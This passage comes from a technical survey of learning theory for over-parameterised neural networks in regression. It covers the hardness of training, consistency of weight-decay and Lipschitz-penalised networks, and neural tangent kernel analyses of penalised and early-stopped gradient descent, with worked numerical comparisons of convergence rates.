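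Pilanci and Ergen also suggest drawing random vectors and keeping only the patterns they produce. In their experiments, this often reached a better solution than ordinary gradient training. According to *Convex Optimization of Spiking Neural Networks with Global and Approximation Guarantees* (2026), Kim and Pilanci proved in 2024 that a relaxed problem over random patterns comes within a logarithmic factor of the optimum. This guarantee is much weaker than the consistency theorems require, since the zero-function example shows that even a factor of two would be too large.

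Hardness results suggest that no polynomial-time training algorithm works for all data in high dimensions. Wang and Pilanci (2023), in *Polynomial-Time Solutions for ReLU Network Training*, show that with weight decay it is NP-hard to come within about 0.6% of the optimal objective value, even when all labels are equal. They reduce from Max-Cut, the problem of splitting a graph's nodes into two groups with as many edges as possible between them. The theorem covers worst-case data and hinge-type losses for labels $\pm1$, not the squared error. Training on random samples from a smooth regression function could be easier, but nobody has shown that it is.

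Parhi and Nowak mention another option, which is to add neurons one at a time. Each step must find the neuron that correlates best with the current residuals, and Pilanci and Ergen point out that this is a non-convex problem with no known efficient algorithm. Convex duality can in principle certify a trained network afterwards by giving a lower bound on the optimal value. But checking a candidate certificate means maximising over all possible neurons, which Wang and Pilanci link to Max-Cut.

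For plain gradient descent with weight decay, the global minima of the convex problem correspond to stationary points of the objective, but training need not end at one of them. Yang and Zhou leave open whether NTK or mean-field methods can close this gap. Noisy gradient descent has guarantees in the mean-field regime, but other proofs that cover training rely on kernels. *Sharp Generalization for Nonparametric Regression in Interpolation Space* (2026), for example, also uses local Rademacher complexity. It proves a minimax rate for a two-layer ReLU network with a fixed attention step, with both layers trained by early-stopped gradient descent. The proof shows that after every step the network is the sum of a bounded-norm function in a kernel's Hilbert space and a small remainder. Kernel gradient descent attains the same rate.

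## Penalised networks of greater depth and other activations

Yang and Zhou's rates for shallow ReLU networks rely on detailed approximation theory, but consistency needs only a few general properties of a network and its penalty. Zhan and Xia use such properties to build a framework for penalised least squares that also covers other activations, though with slower rates.

### Conditions for consistency at any width

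Let $J$ be a penalty on networks of width $m$. Apart from technical assumptions, Zhan and Xia require three things:

- **Complexity:** networks with $J(f)\le B$ can match random signs at the sample inputs only to order $B/\sqrt n$ on average, whatever their width.
- **Size:** a network's output is never larger than a constant times $J(f)$.
- **Approximation:** at every width $m$, some network $g$ has a squared distance from the target of order $m^{-\alpha}$ or less, and a penalty of order $m^\beta$ or less.

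With the penalty included, the comparison between $\hat f$ and $g$ from the previous section becomes

$$\|\hat f-f^*\|_n^2+\lambda J(\hat f)\le\|g-f^*\|_n^2+\lambda J(g)+\frac2n\sum_{i=1}^n\eta_i\big(\hat f(X_i)-g(X_i)\big),$$

where $\eta_i$ is the noise. By the complexity condition, the last term is at most of order $(J(\hat f)+J(g))/\sqrt n$, up to logarithms. If $\lambda$ is a large enough multiple of $\log n/\sqrt n$, half of the penalty on the left absorbs the part with $J(\hat f)$. What remains is

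$$\|\hat f-f^*\|_n^2+\frac\lambda2J(\hat f)\le C\Big(m^{-\alpha}+\frac{m^\beta\log n}{\sqrt n}\Big).$$

With $\beta=0$, the second term does not depend on the width, so the bound stays small even when the width is exponential in $n$. The bound applies to the error at the sample points. When the first term is no larger than the second, it also implies that $J(\hat f)$ is bounded, and the error at new inputs then has the same order.

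For $0<\beta<1/2$, Zhan and Xia allow widths up to order $n^{1/2+1/(4\beta)}$, which is larger than $n$. Their second term is $n^{\beta/2-1/4}\log n$, the value of $m^\beta\log n/\sqrt n$ at the largest allowed width $m$.

Neither the limit on $\beta$ nor the limit on the width is necessary. A wide network can reproduce a narrow one by setting its other neurons to zero, so $g$ may have any width $m_0\le m$. Choosing $m_0=n^{1/(2\alpha+2\beta)}$ gives an error of order $n^{-\alpha/(2\alpha+2\beta)}$, up to logarithms, at every width above $m_0$. For shallow ReLU networks with $p<(d+3)/2$, the exponents are $\alpha=2p/d$ and $\beta=(d+3-2p)/(2d)$, which gives $n^{-2p/(d+3+2p)}$, the same rate as in Yang and Zhou's earlier paper. With $d=4$, $p=2$ and a million observations, this rate is 0.0066, ignoring constants and logarithms, whereas Zhan and Xia's second term is 0.42.

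The framework also covers sigmoidal activations. For these, penalising only the outer weights, through $\sum_k|a_k|$, is enough because a sigmoidal neuron is bounded however large its inner weights are. For targets with a bounded Fourier integral of the kind Barron used, $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$, so the error is of order $n^{-1/2}$ up to logarithms. This is Barron's rate, but here it holds at every width above $\sqrt n$.

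Zhan and Xia call this rate nearly minimax and prove a lower bound of order $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$. But they state the lower bound over all targets with a finite Fourier integral, with no common limit on the integral's size. With such a limit, the lower bound fails at least for $d=1$, because the target's derivative is then bounded and local averaging attains the faster rate $n^{-2/3}$.

For deep ReLU networks, Zhan and Xia quote complexity bounds that grow like the square root of the depth. They conclude that consistency would require the depth to grow more slowly than $n$, and they leave deep networks aside. At a fixed depth, however, these bounds do not depend on the width. The approximation condition is a separate problem, and *Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks* (2025) provides approximation bounds for activations whose derivative lies between 0 and 1.

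### Does the error fall twice as width grows?

For narrow networks, counting weights gives a better bound than the penalty does. With $\beta=0$, Zhan and Xia combine the two into

$$m^{-\alpha}+\frac{\log n}{n}\min(m,\sqrt n).$$

If $\alpha\le1$, the error falls steadily with width. If $\alpha>1$, it falls until about $m=n^{1/(\alpha+1)}$, rises until $m=\sqrt n$, and then falls again. They infer that double descent appears when the network approximates the target well, and that otherwise the error only decreases.

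This is less interesting than it sounds because the second descent is very small. A smooth target for a shallow ReLU network has $\alpha=1+3/d$. With $d=4$ and $n=1{,}000{,}000$, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is 0.0003 near width 190, rises to 0.001006 at width 1,000, and can then fall only to 0.001. The bound is therefore lowest for a narrow network. A peak in an upper bound is also weak evidence for a peak in the error, as with the similar claim by Wang and Lin.

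The theorem as printed also needs a correction for $\alpha>1$. For widths below $\sqrt n$, it sets $\lambda$ to at least order $1/m$. If the target is non-zero, either $\lambda J(\hat f)$ or the error is then at least of order $1/m$, which exceeds the bound over most of this range. A penalty of order $m\log n/n$ would avoid the problem.

Zhan and Xia ran a simulation with $d=32$, $n=1{,}024$ and widths from 1 to 3,325, and report that their experiments agree with the theory. At the largest width, a shallow network has about 110 weights per data point. The simulation can reveal little about the cause of a peak in the error, because the number of weights passes $n$ at width 31, very close to $\sqrt n=32$. A peak there would fit equally well with their bound and with the usual explanation, that the error is highest where the network can only just fit the data.

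The theorems assume the exact minimiser. To compute an estimate, Zhan and Xia suggest alternating between two ridge regressions, one for the outer weights and one for the inner weights with each neuron's activation pattern held fixed. Each regression is easy to solve, but the patterns change when the inner weights move, so a step can increase the true objective. The theory does not guarantee that the procedure reaches the global minimum.

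### Weight decay across many layers

The effect of weight decay depends on the network's depth. Zhang and Wang (2022), in *Deep Learning meets Nonparametric Regression*, study parallel networks, which sum the outputs of $M$ separate ReLU subnetworks, each with $L$ layers of weights and a fixed width. The penalty is $\lambda$ times the sum of all squared weights, excluding biases.

Let $v_1,\dots,v_L$ be the sizes of the layers in one subnetwork, measured as the root of the sum of squared weights. As in a shallow network, the layers can be rescaled against each other, so only the product $c=v_1\cdots v_L$ matters. The inequality between arithmetic and geometric means gives

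$$v_1^2+\dots+v_L^2\ \ge\ L\,c^{2/L},$$

with equality when all the layers have the same size. At a minimum, weight decay on the whole network therefore equals $\lambda L\sum_{j=1}^Mc_j^{2/L}$, where $c_j$ acts as the coefficient of a normalised subnetwork. For $L=2$ this is the sum of absolute values from the shallow case. For larger $L$ the power is below 1, which favours a few large coefficients over many small ones. Compare one coefficient of 1 with a hundred coefficients of 0.01. The two have equal penalties at $L=2$, but at $L=4$ the hundred small ones cost 10 times as much, and at $L=10$ about 40 times as much.

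Sparsity is also why the number of subnetworks drops out of the bound. Let $q=2/L$ and suppose $\sum_jc_j^q\le P$. At most $P\tau^{-q}$ coefficients exceed a threshold $\tau$, and the others add up to at most $P\tau^{1-q}$. To approximate the network within $\delta$, it is enough to keep about

$$P^{1/(1-q)}\,\delta^{-q/(1-q)}$$

subnetworks, however large $M$ is. For $P=1$ and $\delta=0.01$ that is 10,000 subnetworks at $L=3$, 100 at $L=4$ and about 3 at $L=10$.

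The targets that benefit are those whose smoothness varies from place to place. Besov spaces describe them with a smoothness $p$ and an exponent $\nu$ that says how roughness is averaged over the domain. With $\nu=\infty$ the worst point counts, as in a Hölder class (at least for fractional $p$), while $\nu=1$ tolerates sharp changes in a few places. A small number of well-placed splines can approximate such a function, and a sparse network can select them. For $p>1+d/\nu$ and $L\ge3$, Zhang and Wang bound the error by

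$$n^{-\frac{2p(1-2/L)}{2p+d-2d/(\nu L)}}+\text{a constant that falls exponentially with }L,$$

up to logarithms. The number of subnetworks only has to be large enough, so the network can have arbitrarily many more weights than data points. As $L$ grows, the exponent approaches the minimax value $2p/(2p+d)$.

At a fixed depth this bound does not establish consistency, because the constant remains. Zhang and Wang suggest a depth of order $\log n$, which makes the constant negligible. At that depth the first term loses only a constant factor, since $n^{1/L}$ stays bounded.

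They present the result as a separation between networks and kernels, and asymptotically it is one, but it needs a lot of depth. Take functions of one variable whose second derivative has bounded total variation, so that $p=3$ and $\nu=1$:

| | Exponent of $n$ |
|---|---|
| Network bound, $L=3$ | 0.32 |
| Network bound, $L=14$ | 0.75 |
| Network bound, $L=62$ | 0.83 |
| Best linear method | 0.83 |
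| Minimax | 0.86 |

So the guarantee for the network overtakes the best linear method only beyond 62 layers. With a million observations, $\log n$ is about 14.

Three further limitations matter for consistency. The error is averaged over the fixed sample inputs, not over new ones. The theorem applies to the global minimiser and gives no guarantee for any training method. The proof also replaces the penalty with a limit $P$ on the coefficients. Each $\lambda$ corresponds to some $P$ for the given sample, but in a non-convex problem $P$ can jump as $\lambda$ changes, so there may be no $\lambda$ that gives a desired $P$. *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) likewise proves its rates for a hard limit on the norm and leaves the rates of the penalised version to future work.

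In Zhang and Wang's experiments, the parallel network followed targets of varying smoothness about as well as wavelets and trend filtering, two classical methods that adapt to local smoothness. Weight decay switched off most subnetworks. An ordinary fully connected network behaved more like a smoothing spline, which suggests that the parallel structure is essential. The later paper *Nonparametric Classification on Low Dimensional Manifolds Using Overparameterized Convolutional Residual Networks* extends the sparsity argument to convolutional networks with infinitely many blocks, though for classification. In *Path Regularization*, Yu (2025) penalises products of weights along paths through ordinary multilayer networks and proves error bounds that do not require a bounded loss.

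### Limits on the Lipschitz constant

Another way to control a deep network is to bound its Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a change in the output to the change in the input that caused it. Jiao, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Convergence Analysis for Over-Parameterized Deep Learning*, fit deep ReLU networks by least squares, subject to a fixed bound on the function's values and first derivatives. Functions with bounded slope are determined up to error $\varepsilon$ by their values on a grid of about $\varepsilon^{-d}$ points, so the bound limits the complexity of the class whatever the networks' width or depth.

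The resulting L2 error is of order $n^{-1/d}$ for $p\ge2$ and $d>2$, at every sufficiently large width. With $d=4$, $p=2$ and a million observations, this rate gives 0.032, compared with a minimax value of 0.001. For sigmoidal networks, bounding derivatives up to order $t<d/2$ improves the rate to $n^{-t/d}$, provided the target is smooth enough. Both results assume that the estimator is the exact constrained minimiser. The paper also acknowledges that there is no well-established method for regularising the derivative norm.

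A computable substitute for the Lipschitz constant is the product of the layers' spectral norms, where the spectral norm of a matrix is the most by which it can stretch a vector. The product is an upper bound but can be far too large. The function $\tfrac12-\sigma(x-\tfrac12)-\sigma(\tfrac12-x)$ has Lipschitz constant 1, while its spectral norms multiply to 2. Composing 20 copies of it raises the product to about a million, though the Lipschitz constant is still 1. The bound is too large because the two neurons in each copy are never active together.

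In *Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) correct for such pairs. Their split norm product $\rho(f)$ leaves out combinations of neurons with exactly opposite inputs, so it equals 1 in this example. The estimator minimises the empirical error plus $\lambda\rho(f)$.

The difficult part is showing that networks with bounded $\rho$ can still approximate smooth targets. Standard constructions build $x^2$ from repeated sawtooth functions, and every repetition multiplies the norm product by about 8.5. Shi and colleagues shrink each sawtooth so its slope never exceeds 1, and they cancel any scaling up between layers with an equal scaling down. With three neurons per layer and $D$ hidden layers, they approximate $x^2$ to within $2^{-D}$ with a norm product of at most 2.4. To combine local polynomials, they start from a coarse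 grid and add successively finer corrections, which are small when the target is smooth.

For $p>d/2+1$ and noise with Gaussian-type tails, the expected L2 error is of order

$$n^{-2p/(2p+d)}(\log n)^{4p/(2p+d)},$$

and the expected Lipschitz constant stays bounded as $n$ grows. The smoothness requirement is almost the same as the threshold $(d+3)/2$ for a finite variation norm. But here the rate keeps improving above it, unlike the bound for penalised shallow networks. The bounded slope also protects against errors in the inputs: moving each test input by up to $\eta$ adds only a term of order $\eta^2$ to the error bound.

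However, this theorem is not about over-parameterised networks, because the width is fixed and the depth is of order $n^{d/(2p+d)}$, up to logarithms. Since $p>d/2+1$, the number of weights grows more slowly than $\sqrt n$. The constants are so large that the networks can still have more weights than data at any realistic sample size. For $d=4$, one component of the construction has width 20,514, or about 420 million weights between neighbouring layers. But the bound on the estimation error is proportional to the number of weights divided by $n$, so it is uninformative until $n$ exceeds the total number of weights, which takes roughly $10^{13}$ observations when $p=4$.

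The penalty thus controls the steepness of the fit, and the limited number of weights controls its complexity. Jiao and colleagues' grid argument suggests that bounded steepness alone would give consistency at any width, though at a slower rate. Neither paper proves this for the penalised estimator.

Shi and colleagues assume that a minimiser exists and do not analyse how to find it. In their simulations they trained networks of width 8 with Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent, and chose $\lambda$ and the depth on validation data. At $n=500$, the penalty reduced the steepest measured slope in all 24 settings, by 31% to 75%. It lowered the test error in every setting with two inputs and usually raised it slightly in those with one input. With two inputs, the deepest network has 681 weights and was trained on 400 points, so the experiments include a slightly over-parameterised case,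 which the theorem does not cover.

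## Gradient descent with an L2 penalty in the kernel regime

The guarantees for penalised networks in the last two sections apply to exact minimisers, which training may not find. *Regularization Matters* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gave an early proof that covers both training and statistical error. It showed that gradient descent with an L2 penalty on a very wide shallow ReLU network approximates kernel ridge regression and attains the minimax rate.

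### The network and its kernel

The network has no biases and a fixed output layer:

$$f_W(x)=\frac1{\sqrt m}\sum_{k=1}^m a_k\,\sigma(w_k\cdot x).$$

Inputs are uniform on the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions. Each $a_k$ is set to $+1$ or $-1$ at random. Training changes only the inner weights, which start as independent normal variables with mean zero and variance $\tau^2$.

The gradient with respect to $w_k$ is $a_kx/\sqrt m$ if the neuron is active at $x$, and zero otherwise. The NTK is therefore $x\cdot x'$ times the share of neurons active at both inputs. For large $m$ this is

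$$k(x,x')=x\cdot x'\,\frac{\pi-\arccos(x\cdot x')}{2\pi}.$$

### Why the network stays close to its linearisation

We first consider gradient descent without a penalty on half the mean squared error, with step size $\eta$. Let $q_t$ be the root mean square residual after $t$ steps. The gradient of the network's output with respect to each neuron's weights has length at most $1/\sqrt m$, so the next step moves those weights by at most $\eta q_t/\sqrt m$.

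As long as the kernel matrix $\mathbf K$ keeps its initial value, the vector of residuals follows

$$u_{t+1}=\Big(I-\frac\eta n\mathbf K\Big)u_t,$$

which is exactly kernel gradient descent. If $\kappa$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $\mathbf K$, the residuals shrink by a factor of at least $1-\eta\kappa/n$ per step. Adding up the geometric series shows that no neuron ever moves further than

$$D=\frac{n\,q_0}{\kappa\sqrt m}.$$

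A neuron can switch on or off at $X_i$ only if $|w_k(0)\cdot X_i|\le D$. The inner product is normal with standard deviation $\tau$, so this happens with probability at most $0.8D/\tau$. The share of neurons that switch therefore falls like $1/\sqrt m$, and the kernel hardly changes. This justifies the assumption used to bound $D$, and a full proof avoids the circularity by induction over the steps.

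Each of the $m$ neurons moves by about $1/\sqrt m$, so the total distance doesn't shrink with width, and it is only true of individual neurons that the weights barely move. *On the linearity of large non-linear models* (2020) makes a similar objection to the usual explanation of the constant kernel. In the ReLU network, each neuron moves so little that few switch on or off.

The argument requires a width of order $n^4/\kappa^4$ (with $q_0=\tau=1$) to keep the change in $\mathbf K$ below $\kappa$. The closest two of $n$ random inputs are about $n^{-2/(d-1)}$ apart, and $\kappa$ cannot be of larger order than this distance because the kernel barely distinguishes them. With $d=4$ and $n=1{,}000$, the width must therefore be at least $10^{20}$, ignoring constants. Hu and colleagues also require a width polynomial in $n$ and $1/\kappa$, and *On the Eigenvalue Decay Rates* (2023) has a similar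 condition for deep networks on general domains. Newer conditions can be milder, such as the one of order $\kappa^{-2}$ for convergence to a global minimum in *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime* (2026).

### The lower bound without a penalty

A network that follows kernel gradient descent eventually fits the noise. Hu and colleagues prove that its L2 error then stays away from zero, unless training stops at a suitable time. The kernel result behind this comes from Raskutti, Wainwright and Yu (2013), in *Early stopping and non-parametric regression*. With the NTK's eigenvalue decay $j^{-d/(d-1)}$ and noise variance $s^2$, it becomes

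$$\mathbf E\,\mathcal E(f_t)\ge\frac14\min\Big\{1,\ \frac{s^2(\eta t)^{(d-1)/d}}{n}\Big\}.$$

The power of $\eta t$ in the bound is the number of coefficients that training has effectively fitted. Once $\eta t$ reaches order $n^{d/(d-1)}$, the bound no longer tends to zero as $n$ grows. Stopping too early also fails, because the bias does not vanish if $\eta t$ stays bounded as $n$ grows.

Hu and colleagues describe the right stopping time as delicate. I think this is more true for achieving the best rate than for consistency. With $d=4$ and a million observations, ignoring constants, the best $\eta t$ is about 2,700 for a target in the NTK's Hilbert space, while the lower bound becomes constant only when $\eta t$ reaches about 100 million. Training ten times too long multiplies the noise error by about 5.6.

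Raskutti and colleagues show the effect in a small simulation with the kernel $\min(x,x')$. They used 100 equally spaced inputs, the target $|x-1/2|-1/2$, noise variance 1 and step size 0.25. The error at the sample points reached its minimum by about the 20th step and then rose.

As mentioned earlier, Haas and colleagues relay an objection that the inconsistency result of Hu and colleagues relies on an unproven result. The gap is probably in the step from sample points to new inputs. Raskutti and colleagues' general theorem gives a lower bound only at the sample points, and they prove only an upper bound for new inputs, yet their corollary states the lower bound for new inputs. An estimate can be wrong at every sample point and right almost everywhere else, as the spiky interpolants showed. The conclusion still looks safe, because Haas and colleagues prove the same failure, at training times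 of the same order, for NTKs whose Hilbert space is a full Sobolev space.

### A penalty that pulls towards zero

The penalised objective is

$$\frac1{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n|Y_i-f_W(X_i)|^2+\frac\lambda2\|W\|^2,$$

where $\|W\|^2$ is the sum of all squared inner weights. The penalty pulls the weights towards zero, not towards their initial values. This seems to break the linearisation, since the weights have to travel a long way from where they started. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Regularization Matters* (an earlier paper with the same main title), note that the usual NTK analysis does not work with a standard L2 penalty.

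The fixed output layer rescues the argument. One gradient step is

$$W_{t+1}=(1-\eta\lambda)W_t+\frac\eta n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(Y_i-f_{W_t}(X_i)\big)\nabla f_{W_t}(X_i),$$

so $W_t$ equals $(1-\eta\lambda)^tW_0$ plus the accumulated updates. Shrinking a neuron's weights towards zero does not change where it is active, because activity depends only on the sign of $w_k\cdot x$. The gradients, and therefore the kernel, stay the same while the weights shrink.

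The $L_2$ penalty has a different effect when both layers are trained. *On the training dynamics of deep networks with $L_2$ regularization* (Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari, 2020) considers infinitely wide networks whose output scales by $c^k$ when all trained weights scale by $c$. Assuming a conjecture about wide networks, it shows that the kernel decays by the factor $e^{-2(k-1)\lambda t}$ at time $t$ under gradient flow. A shallow ReLU network with both layers trained has $k=2$, so its kernel decays, and with squared error its fitted values eventually go to zero. With a fixed output layer, $k=1$ and the kernel does not decay. *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks* (2022) also describes the collapse to zero, and finds that networks can avoid it if their features change enough.

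The same scaling property produces kernel ridge regression. Since $\sigma(z)=z\,\sigma'(z)$, the network satisfies $f_W(x)=W\cdot\nabla f_W(x)$. With the activation patterns fixed, it is a linear model without a constant term, and the minimiser of the penalised objective in that model is

$$k(x,\mathbf X)(\mathbf K+n\lambda I)^{-1}\mathbf Y.$$

A penalty on $\|W-W_0\|^2$ would make the linearisation easier. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) proves that penalised training stays within a fixed distance of the start at any large width, which is possible only if the penalty does not pull such weights to zero. The drawback is statistical. The solution would become

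$$f_{W_0}(x)+k(x,\mathbf X)(\mathbf K+n\lambda I)^{-1}\big(\mathbf Y-f_{W_0}(\mathbf X)\big),$$

so the data would have to correct the random initial function as well as reveal the target. At large width that function has Sobolev smoothness only below 3/2, whatever the dimension. By the bias calculation for ridge regression, it adds an error of order $\tau^2\lambda^{3/d}$. For $d=4$ and the $\lambda$ used below, this is $\tau^2n^{-3/7}$, which is larger than the minimax rate $n^{-4/7}$ if $\tau$ is constant. An initialisation with zero output would avoid the problem. With a pull towards zero, the initial function simply fades during training.

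### The rate and the number of steps

Hu and colleagues assume that the target lies in the NTK's Hilbert space, so $r=1/2$. Since this kernel has $\gamma=(d-1)/d$, the earlier balance of bias and noise gives

$$\lambda\ \text{of order}\ n^{-d/(2d-1)},\qquad \mathcal E(\hat f)\ \text{of order}\ n^{-d/(2d-1)}.$$

This is the minimax rate for the class, and their theorem proves that the trained network attains it. (In their scaling, which does not divide the squared error by $n$, the penalty strength is $n^{(d-1)/(2d-1)}$.)

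Training must be long enough for the initial function to fade, but short enough that the shrunken initial weights still dominate the accumulated updates. If training runs too long, the updates start to determine which neurons are active. Hu and colleagues therefore require $\eta\lambda t$ to lie between two logarithms, the upper of which grows with the width.

A rough calculation shows how much room this leaves. The updates to one neuron add up to at most about $1/(\lambda\sqrt m)$, while its initial weights have shrunk to about $\tau e^{-\eta\lambda t}$. The ratio of the two controls how many neurons switch, and dividing it by $\lambda$ bounds the resulting change in the fitted values. For that change to stay within the statistical error,

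$$n^{d/(4d-2)}\ \lesssim\ \frac{e^{\eta\lambda t}}{\tau}\ \lesssim\ \sqrt m\,\lambda^2\,n^{-d/(4d-2)}.$$

The two limits are equal at a width of order $n^{6d/(2d-1)}$. For $d=4$ and $n=1{,}000$, that is about 20 billion neurons, ignoring constants. With a trillion neurons and $\tau=1$, $\eta t$ should lie between about 100 and 200.

Inside this window, the trained network's L2 error is optimal even though its optimisation error, measured as the gap between its objective and the minimum, is very large. In the example with a trillion neurons, the leftover initial weights still contribute about 17 million to the penalty at $\eta t=200$, while the minimum of the whole objective is of the order of the noise variance. These leftover weights hardly affect predictions because their random signs cancel.

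The global minimiser is also a different estimator. Replacing one neuron by $N$ copies, each with $1/N$ of its inner weights and the same output sign, leaves the function unchanged and divides the penalty by $N$. At large width, the best arrangement concentrates neurons in the useful directions, and its penalty is between one and two times the squared variation norm (without biases). The theorem therefore shows that training passes close to kernel ridge regression and stays there for a while, but not that gradient descent finds the variation-norm estimator. *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (2026) reviews what can follow, including a proof that smooth homogeneous models switch sharply from kernel behaviour to a different regime.

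### The smoothness condition

On the sphere, a function must have Sobolev smoothness $p=d/2$ to belong to this Hilbert space. The rate matches the general formula $n^{-2p/(2p+d-1)}$, with $d-1$ in place of $d$ because the sphere has one dimension fewer than the surrounding space.

| $d$ | Smoothness required | Exponent of $n$ in the rate | L2 rate at $n=1{,}000{,}000$ | Minimax exponent for $p=2$ |
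|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 0.57 | 0.0004 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.53 | 0.0007 | 0.31 |
| 40 | 20 | 0.51 | 0.0009 | 0.09 |

The rate looks almost independent of dimension only because the smoothness requirement grows with it.

Smoothness isn't sufficient, though, because the network has no biases. Since $\sigma(z)-\sigma(-z)=z$,

$$f_W(x)-f_W(-x)=\frac1{\sqrt m}\sum_{k=1}^ma_k\,w_k\cdot x,$$

so the odd part of every such network is linear, at any width and after any training. The target $x_1^3$, where $x_1$ is the first coordinate, has derivatives of every order, but for $d=4$ the L2 error cannot fall below $1/64$, a fifth of the target's mean square. The assumption that the target lies in the Hilbert space excludes this case. For a network without biases, it therefore means Sobolev smoothness $d/2$ together with a linear odd part. Adding a bias to each neuron removes the restriction on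 the odd part.

### Experiments

Hu and colleagues report that their simulations agree with the theory, and that the L2 penalty made training more robust and worked for a wider range of networks. One would expect this robustness, since the penalised estimator settles near the ridge solution while the unpenalised one keeps fitting noise.

Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari tested the dynamics more directly, though with both layers trained. They used a two-layer ReLU network of width 100,000, a subset of the MNIST handwritten digits labelled even or odd, and $\lambda=0.002$. The training loss followed a fixed-kernel linear model's prediction until that model was almost fully trained. The loss then began to rise, as expected from the decaying kernel. At late times the network departed from the infinite-width theory, and they attribute this departure to its finite width.

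In their larger experiments on image classification, the number of steps to the best test accuracy was proportional to $1/(\eta\lambda)$ over six orders of magnitude of $\eta\lambda$. One of the networks had three hidden layers of 2,048 neurons and was trained on 512 images of digits. The theorem's window scales the same way, up to logarithmic factors. But these ordinary networks may not be in the kernel regime, so the agreement is weak evidence for the theorem's mechanism.

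### The cost of fixed features

The main limitation is that the proof works by making the network equivalent to kernel ridge regression, which needs no network. With $n=1{,}000$, kernel ridge regression takes around a billion operations, while a hundred training steps with a trillion neurons and $d=4$ take about $4\times10^{17}$ operations.

Like its kernel, the network also cannot concentrate on the few directions that matter for a particular target. Wei and colleagues construct a $d$-dimensional classification problem in which the optimal regularised network needs on the order of $d$ samples, while the NTK needs at least order $d^2$. Their separation concerns the global optimum of the regularised network, which the kernel argument does not cover.

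Later proofs in the kernel regime relax other assumptions. *A Non-Parametric Regression Viewpoint* (Suh, Ko and Huo, 2022) extends the lower bound and the penalised rate to deep ReLU networks. Zhou and colleagues prove that plain and stochastic gradient descent attain the minimax rate for deep networks with smooth activations and polynomial width whenever $2r+\gamma>1$. With $\gamma=1/2$, this condition holds for every $r>1/4$, so the target no longer has to lie in the kernel's Hilbert space.

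A kernel analysis of training with weight decay does not require fixed features. *A Generalized Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis for Two-layer Neural Networks* (2020) adds noise to the gradients and shows that the kernel comparison holds even when individual weights move far, provided that their overall distribution stays close to the initial one. Proofs that let the distribution itself move need mean-field methods.

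## Gradient descent stopped early

A wide network does not need a penalty if training stops before the network fits the noise. For kernels, early stopping also avoids the saturation of ridge regression. Zhou and colleagues extend this advantage to ordinary deep networks with smooth activations, and their theorem gives an explicit width.

### The network and its kernel

Inputs lie on the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions and responses in $[-1,1]$. The network has $L$ hidden layers of width $m$ and no biases:

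$$f_W(x)=a\cdot h^{(L)},\qquad h^{(l)}=\sqrt{\frac{c}{m}}\;\sigma\big(W_lh^{(l-1)}\big),\qquad h^{(0)}=x,$$

where the constant $c$ keeps the layers at a stable size. The activation and its first two derivatives must be bounded and continuous. The logistic function and the hyperbolic tangent qualify, but the ReLU does not. Training changes all the hidden weights and leaves the output weights $a$ alone.

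All weights start as standard normal variables, but the neurons of the last hidden layer come in pairs with equal incoming weights and opposite output weights. The initial output is therefore zero, so the data do not have to correct a random starting function. The pairing also has a side effect. Any change in an earlier layer reaches both neurons of a pair equally, and their opposite output weights cancel it. At initialisation, only the last hidden layer has a non-zero gradient, and the neural tangent kernel is the limit of

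$$\big(h^{(L-1)}(x)\cdot h^{(L-1)}(x')\big)\;\frac cm\sum_{k=1}^m a_k^2\,\sigma'(z_k)\,\sigma'(z_k'),$$

where $z_k$ and $z_k'$ are the inputs to the $k$-th neuron of that layer. The earlier layers act as a fixed random transformation of the data. So this is a theorem about a deep network, but not about a network that benefits from learning features in its lower layers.

### How closely the network follows the kernel

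Let $f_t$ be the network after $t$ steps of size $\eta$, and let $g_t$ be the result of gradient descent with the limiting kernel on the same data. Zhou and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

$$\int (f_t-g_t)^2\,d\rho\ \le\ \frac{C^L d\,(\eta t)^4\log^2m}{m},$$

where $C$ depends only on the activation. The bound holds for $\eta t$ between 1 and order $n/\log n$, provided the width is large enough to keep the right-hand side below a constant.

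The linearisation argument in the previous section relied on residuals shrinking geometrically, so the required width depended on the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix. Limiting the training time removes the need for geometric shrinkage. With a small step size, each step lowers the objective by at least $\eta/2$ times the squared length of the gradient. The objective starts at 1/2 or less, so these squared lengths, multiplied by $\eta$, add up to at most 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the weights together move no further than $\sqrt{\eta t}$. The paper's proof gives $2\sqrt{\eta t}$, which is 20 at $\eta t=100$, whereas a single $m\times m$ weight matrix starts with length about $m$.

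The proof then adds up three gaps. The squared gap between the network and its linearisation is of order $(\eta t)^3/m$. The squared gap between the linearisation and gradient descent with the network's own random kernel is of order $(\eta t)^4/m$. The third gap comes from replacing the random kernel with its limit. A prediction is a sum of kernel values weighted by accumulated residuals, and these weights total about $\eta t$. If the two kernels differ by at most $\varepsilon$ at every pair of inputs, the predictions therefore change by up to $\eta t\varepsilon$. The new predictions also alter all later residuals, which raises the total change to order $(\eta t)^2\varepsilon$. Since $\varepsilon$ is of order $\sqrt{d/m}$, up to a logarithm and the depth factor, squaring gives the bound above.

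### Rate and stopping time

The theorem needs two conditions on the kernel and the target. One is the source condition with exponent $r$. The other limits the size of the kernel's function space through an exponent $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$\sum_j\frac{\mu_j}{\mu_j+\lambda}\le C\lambda^{-\gamma}\quad\text{for all }\lambda>0.$$

The sum is the number of coefficients that ridge regression effectively fits at strength $\lambda$. Eigenvalues of order $j^{-1/\gamma}$ satisfy the condition. If $2r+\gamma>1$, a constant step size and a stopping time of order $n^{1/(2r+\gamma)}$ give an L2 error of order

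$$n^{-2r/(2r+\gamma)},$$

up to a factor $\log^4n$. This is the minimax rate. The required width is of order $C^Ld\,n^{(2r+4)/(2r+\gamma)}$, again up to logarithms, which is exactly what keeps the gap between network and kernel below the statistical error.

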